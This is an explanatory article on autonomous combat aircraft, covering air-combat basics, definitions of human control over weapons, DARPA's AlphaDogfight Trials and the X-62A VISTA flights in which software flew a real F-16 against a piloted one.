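# Autonomous combat aircraft and the race to use AI in war

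## How air combat works and what a machine can take over

An uncrewed combat aircraft is a military aircraft that can carry weapons and has no one aboard. A person may fly it over a radio link, software may fly it, or the two may share the work. Air forces have long used remotely flown aircraft to watch and bomb targets on the ground, but left fights between aircraft to pilots in cockpits. In 2020 software beat a trained fighter pilot in a simulator. Since then, software has flown a real F-16 fighter against a piloted one and controlled uncrewed jets built to carry air-to-air missiles. The United States and China both run such programmes, and governments have argued in Geneva over whether to limit weapons that pick their own targets. Software can take over some parts of a fighter pilot's job and leave the rest to a person, so judging these developments requires knowing what the job involves.

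### Close combat and long-range combat

In a dogfight, or combat within visual range, the pilots are close enough to see each other, and manoeuvre largely decides the outcome. To hit a turning aircraft with a gun, an attacker has to fly in the same plane of motion, come within range and aim ahead of the target, which keeps moving while the bullets travel. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015), a study for an American defence think tank, puts that lead at up to 30 metres in the middle of the Second World War and at 100 metres or more for the jets of Korea and Vietnam. Pilots call the region of distance and angle in which a shot can hit the weapons engagement zone. Each pilot tries to get the other aircraft into his own zone while staying out of his opponent's. Early heat-seeking missiles worked only when fired from a cone about 30 degrees wide behind the target, but later ones can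 hit from any side.

Pilots also have to manage energy. An aircraft's energy per unit of weight is its height plus v²/2g, where v is its speed and g the acceleration of gravity, so a pilot can trade height for speed and back. Hard turns use up energy. The Aviationist's *Here Are The Basic Fighter Maneuvers Fundamentals You Need To Understand Dogfights* (2020) describes two basic kinds of turning fight. In a one-circle fight, the aircraft turn nose to nose, and the tighter turning radius wins. In a two-circle fight, they chase each other's tails, and the rate of turn, in degrees per second, matters most.

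Beyond visual range, crews fight with radar, infrared sensors and missiles, at distances of up to about 100 kilometres. A pilot searching by eye is unlikely to spot a fighter much more than four kilometres away. *BVR Gym* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a fight unfolds and presents a simulator for it, built at the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the KTH university. The missile climbs into thinner air to extend its range, then steers to intercept. The defender turns away and dives, because thicker air slows the missile. He may have seen the flash of the launch but usually can't track the missile, which is too small for his radar to detect at long range. Deciding when to fire is hard, because shooting early may give away a pilot's position and waiting may let the enemy shoot first.

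Most air-to-air kills now come from missiles. Stillion's database lists 498 claimed kills since the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, of which 440 were by missile and 30 by gun. In the 1991 Gulf War, American pilots did serious manoeuvring in only four of their 33 engagements with fixed-wing aircraft. The evidence is thin, because air forces of equal strength have seldom met in recent decades, but it means that a program that wins dogfights is good at the less common kind of fight.

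### From detection to assessment

An engagement at either distance follows the same steps: detect, identify, track, decide, fire and assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine and the Mitchell Institute (2023) both list the US Air Force's terms for them as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and officers call the sequence the kill chain. In 1991 the sequence typically began with a radar aircraft, which picked up Iraqi jets when they were more than 130 kilometres from the American fighters. The fighters' own radars found the jets at an average of 78 kilometres, and in the long-range engagements the pilots fired at about 19. Someone then had to check whether the target was down or needed a second missile.

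It is hard to tell whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. Military aircraft carry a device that answers a coded radio signal from their own side, but a friendly aircraft may fail to answer because its device is broken. Stillion gives the example of a day early in the 1991 war, when coalition aircraft flew almost 800 combat sorties over Iraq and the Iraqis flew 25. If the device worked 95 percent of the time, about 40 friendly aircraft would have failed to answer, so an aircraft that did not answer would have been more likely to be a friend than an enemy. Crews therefore wanted further evidence, such as a radar aircraft's report that the unknown aircraft had taken off from an Iraqi base, or a radar echo from its engine blades that matched a known enemy type.

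### Four tasks for software

Software may take over four tasks in air combat: flying the aircraft, choosing the tactic, identifying the target and authorising the shot. The U.S. Air Force's training manual for fighter pilots, *AETCTTP11-1* (2009), has instructors sort students' mistakes into errors of perception, decision and execution, which roughly correspond to identification, tactics and flying. The scheme doesn't cover authorising a shot, which depends on who has the right to order an attack, and skill at the other three tasks doesn't confer that right.

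Engineers already separate flying from tactics. In Scukins and colleagues' simulator, an autopilot holds the aircraft steady and carries out the turns, while the agent (the software that observes the situation and chooses the next action) sets only heading, altitude and thrust. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) uses nearly the same arrangement for four types of American fighter, but its agent also decides when to release a weapon. In the code, firing is one more output alongside heading and speed, so developers have to add a separate step if a person is to approve it.

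In this hypothetical engagement, software chooses an uncrewed jet's path, tactic and moment of launch, while a human pilot decides whether to attack. The jet is flying 30 kilometres ahead of her fighter when its radar picks up two aircraft 80 kilometres away. Neither answers the friend-or-foe signal, and the software matches the radar echoes from their engines to an enemy aircraft type. It sends the pilot a short message with the two contacts and its reasons for classifying them as hostile. While she reads, the jet climbs and turns on its own to bring its missiles within reach. She checks with a radar aircraft that no friendly flight or airliner is in the area, then approves an attack on those two aircraft. The software waits until the nearer one is inside the weapons engagement zone, fires and turns the jet away.

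### In the loop, on the loop, and autonomous

The pilot in that story is a human in the loop, because a person must approve each attack. If the jet would instead fire unless she pressed a stop button within 20 seconds, she would be a human on the loop, who watches and can stop it. A third possibility is that before take-off a commander cleared the jet to attack any aircraft of that enemy type inside a marked area for an hour, and nobody is watching. The jet is then an autonomous weapon system with no one in or on the loop. Once activated, it selects and attacks targets such as these two aircraft without further human action, though the flight could look identical in all three cases.

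American policy uses different words for much the same divisions. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) equates this with a human in the loop. A supervised weapon, which a human on the loop can stop, still counts as autonomous under the directive.

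It is hard to define what counts as selecting a target. Under the directive an operator may select a "specific target group", and the department's example is a particular flight of enemy aircraft, so the pilot's approval of two contacts would qualify. A model of aircraft is too general, and the commander's order before take-off would not qualify. The boundary between the two is vague, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that nobody outside the department knows how it interprets the phrase. Diplomats have reached a similar view of the commander's order. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, a draft by the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty of 1980, says that a weapon can still be autonomous when a person has set the parameters of its targets. According to a United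 Nations transcript, the group heard at a session in September 2026 that a system that finds its own targets within a class still meets the definition.

None of these definitions mentions artificial intelligence. The Turkish broadcaster Anews noted in a November 2026 explainer that many military drones are not autonomous weapons, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI.

### How an agent learns to fight

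Most of the agents that have fought pilots learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. At each step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. The simulator then works out what happens next and returns a reward. The rule that links states to actions is called the policy. Training adjusts the policy over many simulated fights to raise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Scukins and colleagues describe a simple case in which an F-16 has to escape a missile. The agent gets no reward until the end, when it receives one equal to the smallest distance there was between it and the missile, which is zero if the missile hits. It has to discover for itself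 that moves such as diving or turning away earn a higher reward. Long-range combat is harder to learn than a dogfight because it unfolds slowly and rewards are rare, so the agent needs a lot of trial and error before it learns anything.

The designer chooses the reward, which is the agent's only goal. If the reward leaves out fuel or a wingman's safety, training gives the agent no incentive to save fuel or protect the wingman.

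### What removing the pilot may gain and lose

One expected benefit of automation is faster reaction. On the first day of the 1991 Gulf War, two Iraqi MiG-21s flew head-on at four American F/A-18s. The warning came when the MiGs were 28 kilometres away and closing at 1,200 knots, which left 45 seconds before the formations met. The Americans shot down both within 20 seconds. Software can react in a fraction of a second. It may also avoid an old problem in dogfights, where a pilot who concentrates on aiming loses track of other aircraft. A US Air Force study of 112 engagements from Vietnam found that 80 percent of the crews who were shot down had not known an attack was coming. But if a person must approve the shot, the few seconds she spends deciding may be longer than the time the software needs for everything else.

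An aircraft without a pilot could also, in principle, turn harder than a crewed one. Trained pilots can bear about 9 g, nine times their normal weight, but only briefly, and one who writes for Fighter Sweep describes the strain of twisting his neck to watch an attacker behind him through a high-g turn. Stillion notes, however, that an airframe built for sustained 9-g turns must be three times as strong as one built for 3 g, which adds weight and therefore cost. An uncrewed jet saves money on the cockpit, the ejection seat and the flying hours that keep a pilot in practice, but building it for violent manoeuvre would use up much of that saving. The surest advantage of having no crew aboard is that a commander can send the aircraft where he would hesitate to send people.

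The expected weaknesses start with the sensors. A modern jammer can record an incoming radar pulse and send back exact copies, so the radar shows false aircraft it cannot tell from real ones. This hurts piloted fighters too, but the agent of Scukins and colleagues trains in a simulation where the enemy's position is always known and nothing interferes with it, so the agent never encounters a false target. The American directive lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure in autonomous weapons. Records of real long-range combat are too scarce to help much with training. Missile performance is also secret, so the Swedish team had to base its missile on published estimates, though it warns that small changes in equipment may drastically change who wins. An agent may do worse in real flight with real sensors than it did in the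 simulator, a loss engineers call the gap between simulation and flight.

### Four kinds of evidence

News reports tend to lump together tests that prove very different amounts. In a simulated contest, such as the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, equations represent the aircraft, the air and the weapons, and a win shows that the agent has learned to fight well within that simulation. A live contest without weapons puts the software into a real aircraft. In 2023, the *ACE* programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had software fly an F-16 against a piloted one. Such a flight tests how well the software carries over from simulation to real flight, but nobody fires and both sides keep to safety rules. One-on-one contests also simplify air combat, since the Air Force manual treats two aircraft working together as the basic fighting unit.

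In another kind of trial, an uncrewed jet fires a missile at a target drone. A hit shows that the aircraft can carry, aim and release the weapon and that the missile can find its target. But the drone normally flies where the testers want it and does not shoot back. Missiles that do well in tests can do much worse in combat, as the United States found in Vietnam. Prewar tests led it to expect its Sparrow missile to succeed 71 percent of the time and its Sidewinder 65 percent, but in combat between 1965 and 1968 they succeeded 8 and 15 percent of the time. Designers had built both missiles to hit large bombers on steady courses at high altitude, while the North Vietnamese flew small fighters that turned hard and stayed low. The electronics were also unreliable. By 1991, after two decades of redesign, US Air Force crews hit with about half of their Sparrows and two-thirds of their Sidewinders.

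The enemy chooses the time, the place and the tricks only in combat. Even combat records need checking, because crews under fire overcount their victories in good faith. Between December 1950 and July 1951, American F-86 pilots over Korea claimed 45 victories against Russian MiG-15s, but Russian records opened after the Cold War show 19 losses.

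## The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020

Software had beaten an experienced officer in simulated air combat before 2020. The best-known case is ALPHA, a program that the Cincinnati company Psibernetix wrote with support from the US Air Force's research laboratory. In October 2015 Gene Lee, a retired colonel and graduate of the Air Force's weapons school, flew against it in a simulator. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) reports that he never scored a kill and that ALPHA shot him down every time.

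ALPHA chose its actions with fuzzy logic, which sorts measurements into verbal categories such as "far away" or "very threatening" and applies if-then rules to them. Under one rule, it fired if the launch computer's confidence was moderate and the expected accuracy was very high. ALPHA used more than 150 inputs. Even with only three categories for each, a table of every combination would need over 3¹⁵⁰ rules, a 72-digit number. The designers therefore split the problem into a tree of smaller decisions, such as tactics, firing and evasion, that each needed only a few inputs. To tune the rules, they generated many random versions, had each one fight, and bred the next generation from the winners. The combined method is called a genetic fuzzy tree. Reilly (2016) reported in *Beyond video games*, for the University of Cincinnati, that the training ran on a $500 PC.

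Lee's defeats are weaker evidence than they sound. In the mission that Ernest and Cohen describe, ALPHA commanded four aircraft against two, although its missiles had a shorter range and it had no radar aircraft. Lee had helped to devise ALPHA's tactics and is a co-author of the paper. He had flown in fighters, but his job in the Air Force was air battle manager, an officer who directs fighters from the ground or from a radar aircraft. Ernest and Cohen don't say how many fights took place, and they leave formal results to later publications. But ALPHA faced a more realistic problem in two respects than the programs that became famous in 2020. It fought beyond visual range with missiles, and it had to find the enemy with simulated sensors that were noisy and could fail.

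### Eight teams and a three-day final

In September 2019 DARPA began a contest called the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether AI agents could learn to dogfight. The contest was groundwork for ACE, the programme that later put software into a real F-16. DARPA also wanted to attract companies that do not normally work for the Pentagon. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), written by four APL engineers, is the organisers' account. DARPA offered no prize money and chose eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSys Science, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. The smallest team had four people.

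APL supplied practice opponents of increasing difficulty. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level like a cruise missile. A harder one used scripted responses to different situations in the fight, such as braking hard when an attacker closed in from behind. The hardest was trained by reinforcement learning against earlier versions of itself. At the first trial, in November 2019, the teams' agents had trouble simply flying the aircraft. By the second, two months later, the best were making moves that pilots recognised as basic fighter manoeuvres.

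The pandemic turned the final event, on 18–20 August 2020, into an online broadcast. The agents fought APL's programs on the first day and each other on the second. On the third, the top four met in a knockout, with 20 fights to a match. Lockheed Martin's agent beat PhysicsAI's by 13 kills to 2, and Heron's beat Aurora's by 17 to 2. Heron's agent then beat Lockheed's in the last match by 16 to 4. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, put Heron's record against other programs at 213 kills and 16 losses.

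Heron's agent, Falco, then fought a human pilot known only by his call sign, Banger. He flew F-16s for the District of Columbia Air National Guard, had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and had recently graduated from the weapons school's F-16 instructor course. They fought five times, from neutral starting positions at different altitudes, and Falco won every fight without Banger getting a shot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that Banger lasted longer in each round, as he gave up the standard manoeuvres and tried to work out how the agent fought. In the last fight he dived towards the minimum altitude, below which an aircraft counted as lost. This made sense because Heron's agents had broken that limit in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials. But Heron had worked to fix the fault in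 the months before the final, and Falco stayed above the limit.

Lockheed's second-placed agent also beat a graduate of the F-16 instructor course by five fights to none. Its developers have given much more detail about the match and how they built the agent than Heron has about Falco. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023) attribute the wins to aggressive shots from the front and side, and to the pilot's mistakes in giving up good positions.

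### What counted as a hit

The simulator had no trigger and no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside its weapons engagement zone, which was a narrow cone extending from the nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the opponent lost health at a rate of

(3000 − d) / 2500 per second.

The damage rate is 2,000/2,500, or 0.8 per second, at 1,000 feet and 500/2,500, or 0.2 per second, at 2,500 feet. Pope and colleagues do not state how much health an aircraft started with. If it was 1, an attacker had to hold its aim for 1.25 seconds to get a kill at 1,000 feet and 5 seconds at 2,500. A different starting value would change both times, but a kill at 2,500 feet would still take four times as long.

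Published accounts differ on the width of the cone. Pope and colleagues give it an aperture of 2 degrees, while Aviation Week's *DARPA* gives 1 degree. They probably mean the same cone, because Lockheed rewarded its agent for a shot when the nose pointed within 1 degree of the target. On that reading, 2 degrees is the full angle and 1 degree is the largest allowed error on either side. At 3,000 feet, the cone would then be 2 × 3,000 × tan 1°, or about 105 feet (32 metres), wide, roughly twice the length of an F-16. At 1,000 feet it would be 35 feet wide. If 1 degree were the full angle, both widths would be halved. Either way, a jet had to keep its nose pointed very precisely at another fast jet for a second or more.

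### Lockheed's three policies and the selector

Lockheed's agent controlled the simulated F-16 directly, setting the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. These control the aircraft's roll, pitch, yaw and engine power, respectively. Many earlier projects had limited their agents to ready-made manoeuvres or had used a cruder model of the aircraft.

An agent that starts with random movements at this level will almost never point its nose within a degree of its opponent, so it would hardly ever earn a reward for damage to learn from. Engineers call such a reward sparse. One remedy is reward shaping, in which the designers add smaller rewards for things that usually lead to success. Pope and colleagues based these smaller rewards largely on two angles. The track angle is how far the agent's nose points away from the opponent, and the adverse angle is how far the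 agent is from the opponent's tail. Both angles are zero when the agent is directly behind its opponent and pointing straight at it.

They used these angles to train three separate policies, each able to fight a whole battle alone.

The control zone policy learned classic dogfighting. Pilots use the term "control zone" for a region behind an aircraft where its pilot cannot shake off an attacker. The main term of the policy's reward gives an agent well behind its opponent close to 1 for pointing at it and close to 0 for pointing directly away. An agent well in front gets about −1 wherever it points. Other terms reward closing in from behind and penalise flying too low.

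The aggressive shooter and the conservative shooter received no reward for being behind the opponent, so they learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Their penalty for poor aim was the track angle, as a fraction of 180 degrees, raised to the power 4/9. This exponent kept the penalty significant even for small errors. It was 0.28 at 10 degrees and still 0.10 at 1 degree, where a proportional penalty would have been 0.006. The aggressive shooter's weight on a shot rose from 2 at 2,900 feet to 4 at 1,000 feet, so it went for the most damaging shots and accepted more danger. The conservative shooter used a weight of 3 at every distance and tried to keep an attacking position even if it scored slowly.

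Ten times a second, or once for every five control actions, a fourth network called the policy selector chose which of the three policies would fly the aircraft. Lockheed froze the three policies before training the selector so that they would not change while it learned to choose among them. The selector's reward stayed close to the simulator's own scoring, with small added penalties for poor aim and flying low.

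The two levels also had different time horizons. With Lockheed's discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, of an immediate one. A hundred steps take two seconds for the flying policies, which act 50 times a second, and ten seconds for the selector. For the flying policies, a reward ten seconds away counts for less than 1 percent. The selector could therefore learn to accept a worse position for a better one later in the fight, while the flying policies had little incentive to do so.

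All four networks learned by a method called soft actor-critic. An ordinary reinforcement learner seeks the highest expected sum of rewards. This method adds a bonus for variety and seeks the highest expected sum of

r + αH,

where r is the reward at each step, H (the entropy) measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the possible actions, and α sets how much that counts. The bonus keeps the agent trying different moves where it has not yet found a good one. The actor is the policy itself, and the critic is a second network that estimates how much reward will follow a given action in a given state. After each step, the training program compares the critic's estimate with the reward received plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next state, and corrects the critic for the difference. It then adjusts the actor towards the actions that the critic rates highly. The program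 also stored up to five million past experiences and reused them, which mattered because the flight simulation was slow to run.

Lockheed trained the agent with a curriculum, in which the opponents got harder as the agent improved. The agent first fought easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more often than it lost, Lockheed added earlier versions of the agent, its individual policies and imitations of rival teams' agents, for a total of 30 opponents besides the agent itself. The training program more often picked opponents the agent had trouble with, but it picked each one between 0.2 and 11.7 percent of the time. On a rented machine with 64 processors and eight graphics chips, the three policies took up to a month each to reach their best performance, and the selector took up to a week.

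Pope and colleagues compared 13 versions of the complete agent. Each fought 100 times against each of three opponents: the first version, the conservative shooter alone and the aggressive shooter alone. The version they entered in the final won 191 of its 300 fights and lost 57, while the first version had won 157 and lost 105. These figures show that the agent improved, but they are weak evidence of how it would do against unrelated programs, because all three opponents were close relatives of it. They do support the design of switching between policies, since the entered version beat one shooter by 62 fights to 26 and the other by 65 to 16.

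DeMay and colleagues warn that shaped rewards often encourage behaviour the designer did not intend, and that they can keep an agent from finding the best strategy because the designer has already specified part of the answer. APL relied on self-play and a curriculum for its own agents. Lockheed used both, along with shaped rewards, and one of its training choices contributed to its loss in the final.

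### Why Heron's agent won

Heron trained Falco for about five weeks against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. According to Aviation Week, the training covered at least four billion examples and gave Falco the equivalent of 30 years' experience in the F-16. The magazine also mentions billions of dogfights, but 30 years is less than a billion seconds, so each example was more likely a moment of a fight than a whole fight.

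Falco's tactic was to turn towards its opponent at once, fly straight at it with its nose on the target and break away at the last moment. The damage formula shows why this worked. Two jets flying at each other at 370 knots each close at 1,250 feet per second, so they take two seconds to get from 3,000 feet apart to 500. In that time, the damage rate for a jet that holds its aim rises steadily from 0 to 1 per second, which adds up to 1. If each jet starts with a health of 1, one perfect pass is exactly enough to kill. But the distance is the same for both aircraft, so an opponent that aims just as well does just as much damage, and small lapses in aim decide which jet survives.

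Ben Bell, who led the work on Falco, attributed its success to smooth control. Falco acted about ten times a second and learned to plan its path three seconds ahead, while many competitors, including Lockheed, made 50 smaller corrections a second. Bell said both jets would score hits as they approached each other, and Falco gained an advantage in the fractions of a second when the nose of Lockheed's jet drifted off target.

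Lockheed's team found a different cause. Their agent scored 7 percent more shots than Falco in the final, but from further away, so each did less damage. It tended to break off inside 800 feet to get a better position for the next pass, while Falco kept coming. By the formula, a pass that ends at 800 feet does 23 percent less damage than one that continues to 500. Pope and colleagues suspect they taught the agent this habit by accident. While training the two shooters, they had multiplied every aircraft's health by ten so that longer fights would give the agents more shooting experience. Saving itself for the next pass made sense in those fights, but the real contest often ended before the agent got another chance. They had also not let the agent observe its opponent's health, so it could not tell when one more second of fire would win.

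Neither team tested its explanation by rerunning the match with one thing changed. Lockheed's explanation has stronger support because it is based on counts from the fights, and a lead of 7 percent in shots makes it unlikely that Lockheed's agent lost mainly because its aim slipped more often. When that agent survived the first pass, it could usually gain and keep the better position. Falco's 16 to 4 victory therefore reflected the value the scoring rule gave to a head-on pass as much as the agents' relative skill at dogfighting.

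### A difference of one millionth

Lockheed's team also found that the same agent could win a fight on one computer and lose it on another. When they ran identical networks with the same inputs and software on two types of graphics chip, the outputs differed by about one part in a million. They suspected that the chips round numbers differently, but did not confirm it. The agent acts 50 times a second and each action affects the next, so the small differences grew until the two simulated aircraft were flying different paths.

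To fix this, the team trained the agents with measurements truncated to six decimal places and control commands truncated to two, so that both chips would normally arrive at the same command. That made the agent behave consistently in the simulator, but the finding still matters for moving such an agent into an aircraft, because wind, worn parts and measurement errors will disturb a real jet by far more than a millionth. Tiny disturbances may turn losses into wins as well as wins into losses, so they do not necessarily make an agent worse on average. But they make the result of a single fight partly a matter of chance, so judging an agent takes many fights.

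Banger lost all five fights. A pilot with a 30 percent chance of winning each fight would still lose five in a row about one time in six, so the score alone doesn't rule out that he would have won some fights in a longer match. He also never got Falco inside his cone, which is better evidence of a large difference in skill, at least under this simulator's rules.

### Perfect information and other limits

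The most important difference from real combat was that the simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation 50 times a second, with no sensor noise, even when the opponent was directly behind. Falco's tactic depended on precise aim, which requires knowing where the target is. To do damage, an agent had to point its nose within about 52 feet of a target 3,000 feet away, or within about 17 feet of one 1,000 feet away. If a real sensor misjudged the target's position by more than that, an agent could aim exactly where the sensor placed the target and still do no damage. Clouds, glare, jamming or the aircraft's own body might also hide the target completely.

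APL tried to make the contest fair to the pilot. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed the distance to the enemy, the closing speed and the relative altitude, and an icon pointed to the enemy when it was out of sight. DeMay and colleagues say they meant this information to match what the agent received, though Banger still had to read it and turn it into hand movements, while the agent took it in as numbers. But the objection holds even if the contest was fair, because no real fighter has sensors that could supply the agent with such complete and accurate data. The win therefore doesn't show how well Falco would fight with the data a real fighter has. DeMay and colleagues list perfect information among the trial's unrealistic features.

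How much this matters depends on whether an agent's skill fades gradually or collapses as its information gets worse. The trials provide no evidence either way, because nobody ran the agents with noisy data. ALPHA had won with noisy simulated sensors in 2015, which suggests that software can cope with imperfect information, but it fired guided missiles and never had to keep its aircraft's nose within a degree of a target. Lockheed's team planned to add imperfect and partial information to its simulator as a first step towards real aircraft.

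The trials also allowed only one-on-one fights with guns, although most air-to-air kills now come from missiles. Some pilots reject the argument that missiles have made dogfighting obsolete. A US Navy F/A-18 squadron commander, writing for The War Zone, called that argument tired and said the Navy still trains for dogfights constantly.

Falco's head-on attacks broke the rules under which American pilots train. Those rules forbid passing within 500 feet of another aircraft, and Falco sometimes passed within 100 feet. They also forbid gun attacks from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, which excludes attacks from nearly straight ahead. Banger said that years of training under such rules had given him habits that the agent exploited. A real enemy would not have to follow the rules either, so in this respect the simulator was arguably closer to war than the training is.

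But the rules also reflect a danger that the simulator left out. A pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose his own engine. The simulator ended the fight the moment one aircraft's health reached zero, so the winner never had to fly through debris. It also counted a narrow escape as a full victory, and Falco had only a little health left at the end of many of its wins over Lockheed. An air force that fought this way would soon run out of aircraft, unless they were cheap and uncrewed. Pope and colleagues suggest that their more cautious agent might make a better wingman where self-preservation matters most. Banger drew the opposite lesson for uncrewed aircraft, and said he would love to have one take the head-on shot for him.

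Banger sat in a chair with replica controls and felt none of the forces of a hard turn. This probably helped him, since those forces strain a pilot but do not affect software. The headset may have put him at a disadvantage, because fighter pilots do not usually train in virtual reality, as GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered one of the eight teams, pointed out afterwards. But he had watched Falco's earlier fights and could change his tactics between rounds, while the rules did not let the agents learn during the event. The simulated aircraft kept within the limits of a real F-16, so Falco did not win by turning harder than a real one can.

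### What the organisers claimed

DARPA's officials made different claims about the results. In a speech that opened the final, its acting deputy director, David Honey, said the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, the former F-16 pilot who ran the programme, was more careful. He told reporters that the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone, according to Fortune (2020). He said he wanted to earn fighter pilots' respect by showing that an agent could learn basic manoeuvres quickly and use them well. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), he confined the win to "this limited environment". Justin Mock, who commented on the broadcast for DARPA, said in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* that the software worked in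 one specific scenario and that the trials were in no way definitive about what an AI pilot could do.

The trials achieved Javorsek's aim. After his defeat, Banger said it would be dishonest to claim that he did not trust the agent's ability to aim and score kills. DARPA needed that kind of trust for ACE, in which software would handle the dogfight while the pilot directed several aircraft at once. Tim Grayson, the head of the office that ran ACE, said DARPA had chosen dogfighting because it has fixed rules and a limited set of possibilities, which suits machine learning. He thought machines were still a long way from making the intuitive decisions involved in managing a battle.

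The trial showed that teams with no prize to win could, within a year, produce agents that outflew and outshot a highly trained pilot when both knew exactly where the other was. It did not test identification or the decision to attack, because the only other aircraft was always an enemy. Javorsek estimated that even a perfect, finished system would need about ten years to get into a fighter such as the F-15 or F-16, and he expected uncrewed aircraft to get it first. Test flights came much sooner. By 2024, an agent had flown a real fighter with Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall in the front seat, as Fortune (2024) reported.

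## The X-62A: software flies a real fighter against a piloted one

The jet that carried Kendall is the X-62A VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft), a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. It has flown since the 1990s, and until recently its job was to imitate other aircraft, which it does by using its computers to change how it responds to the stick. Because software already translated the pilot's movements into movements of the control surfaces, engineers could replace the pilot's commands with an agent's. Hatch and Kozaitis, in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, date the upgrade that prepared the jet for this to 2022.

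Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, explains that high risk and the lack of independent control had kept machine learning out of systems on which an aircraft's safety depends. The X-62A addresses this by carrying a safety pilot who can disconnect the agent at any time. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) used the aircraft to learn whether pilots could trust such software in close combat. Bill Gray, the USAF Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that dogfighting was only the problem they had to solve to start testing AI in the air.

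### From simulated enemies to a piloted F-16

In early December 2022, four developers flew their agents in the jet over several days. They were the companies EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI, and APL, the laboratory that had run the 2020 contest. DARPA had planned to try the agents in smaller aircraft first, but skipping that stage saved a year or more, according to its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The opponents and weapons on these flights were simulated. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that agents from a second programme flew long-range engagements in the same jet, sometimes within hours of ACE's dogfights, because engineers needed only minutes to switch the software.

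ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 before the first fight with a piloted aircraft, so the total would be above 21.

Over a couple of weeks in September 2023, agents in the X-62A fought a piloted F-16. These were the first such tests in the air, according to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024). Nobody fired live weapons. The testers first had the agent defend itself, then let it attack, and finally flew the two jets at each other nose to nose. Some fights began with one aircraft at a disadvantage. Lt. Col. Maryann Karlen, the school's deputy commandant, says the jets got "as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour" in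 a DARPA video quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

Karlen's figure of 1,200 miles per hour is far more likely to be the speed at which the jets approached each other than the speed of each jet, though Karlen does not specify. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they flew at Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, but a jet turning at 9 g at 1,200 miles per hour would fly a circle more than six kilometres across, too wide for a dogfight. Two jets at 600 miles per hour each would also match the later flight with Kendall, when the X-62A flew at a little over 550. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, two aircraft cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot would have had about a second to notice and correct a wrong turn, so the switch in the cockpit offered little protection at the most dangerous moment.

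The separation also made these fights different from the one Falco won in 2020. Under that contest's damage formula, a head-on pass that ended at 2,000 feet would do only 16 percent of the damage of one that continued to 500 feet.

### An unpublished score and some remarks

The Air Force did not disclose who won. Officials cited national security, and Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who ran ACE for DARPA, told reporters that the question did not capture the nuance of the testing. He said the agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation.

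On 2 May 2024, Kendall sat in the front seat of the X-62A for about an hour while it fought an F-16. He pressed a button on the stick to start each engagement, but otherwise neither he nor the safety pilot behind him touched the controls. An Associated Press reporter watched the flight. *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader for a historic ride* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) says that the jet pulled 5 g and that the two aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other, half the closest distance that Karlen gave for 2023.

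DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024) reports that a week later Kendall called it "roughly an even fight" against a very good pilot with two or three thousand hours of experience, and said the automation "would have performed better" against a less experienced one. The first remark is a passenger's impression from 10 or 12 set-ups divided among three versions of the software, or about four for each. The second is a prediction, since no inexperienced pilot flew against the agents that day. Kendall also had a reason to be generous, because he was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 AI-enabled aircraft and had come to Edwards partly to show confidence in the technology. But he told the same audience that the technology was "not quite ready yet".

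The Associated Press went further and wrote that some versions of the software were already beating human pilots in air combat. It named no source and gave no numbers. The claim may be true, since software with an even record against pilots would have won some fights.

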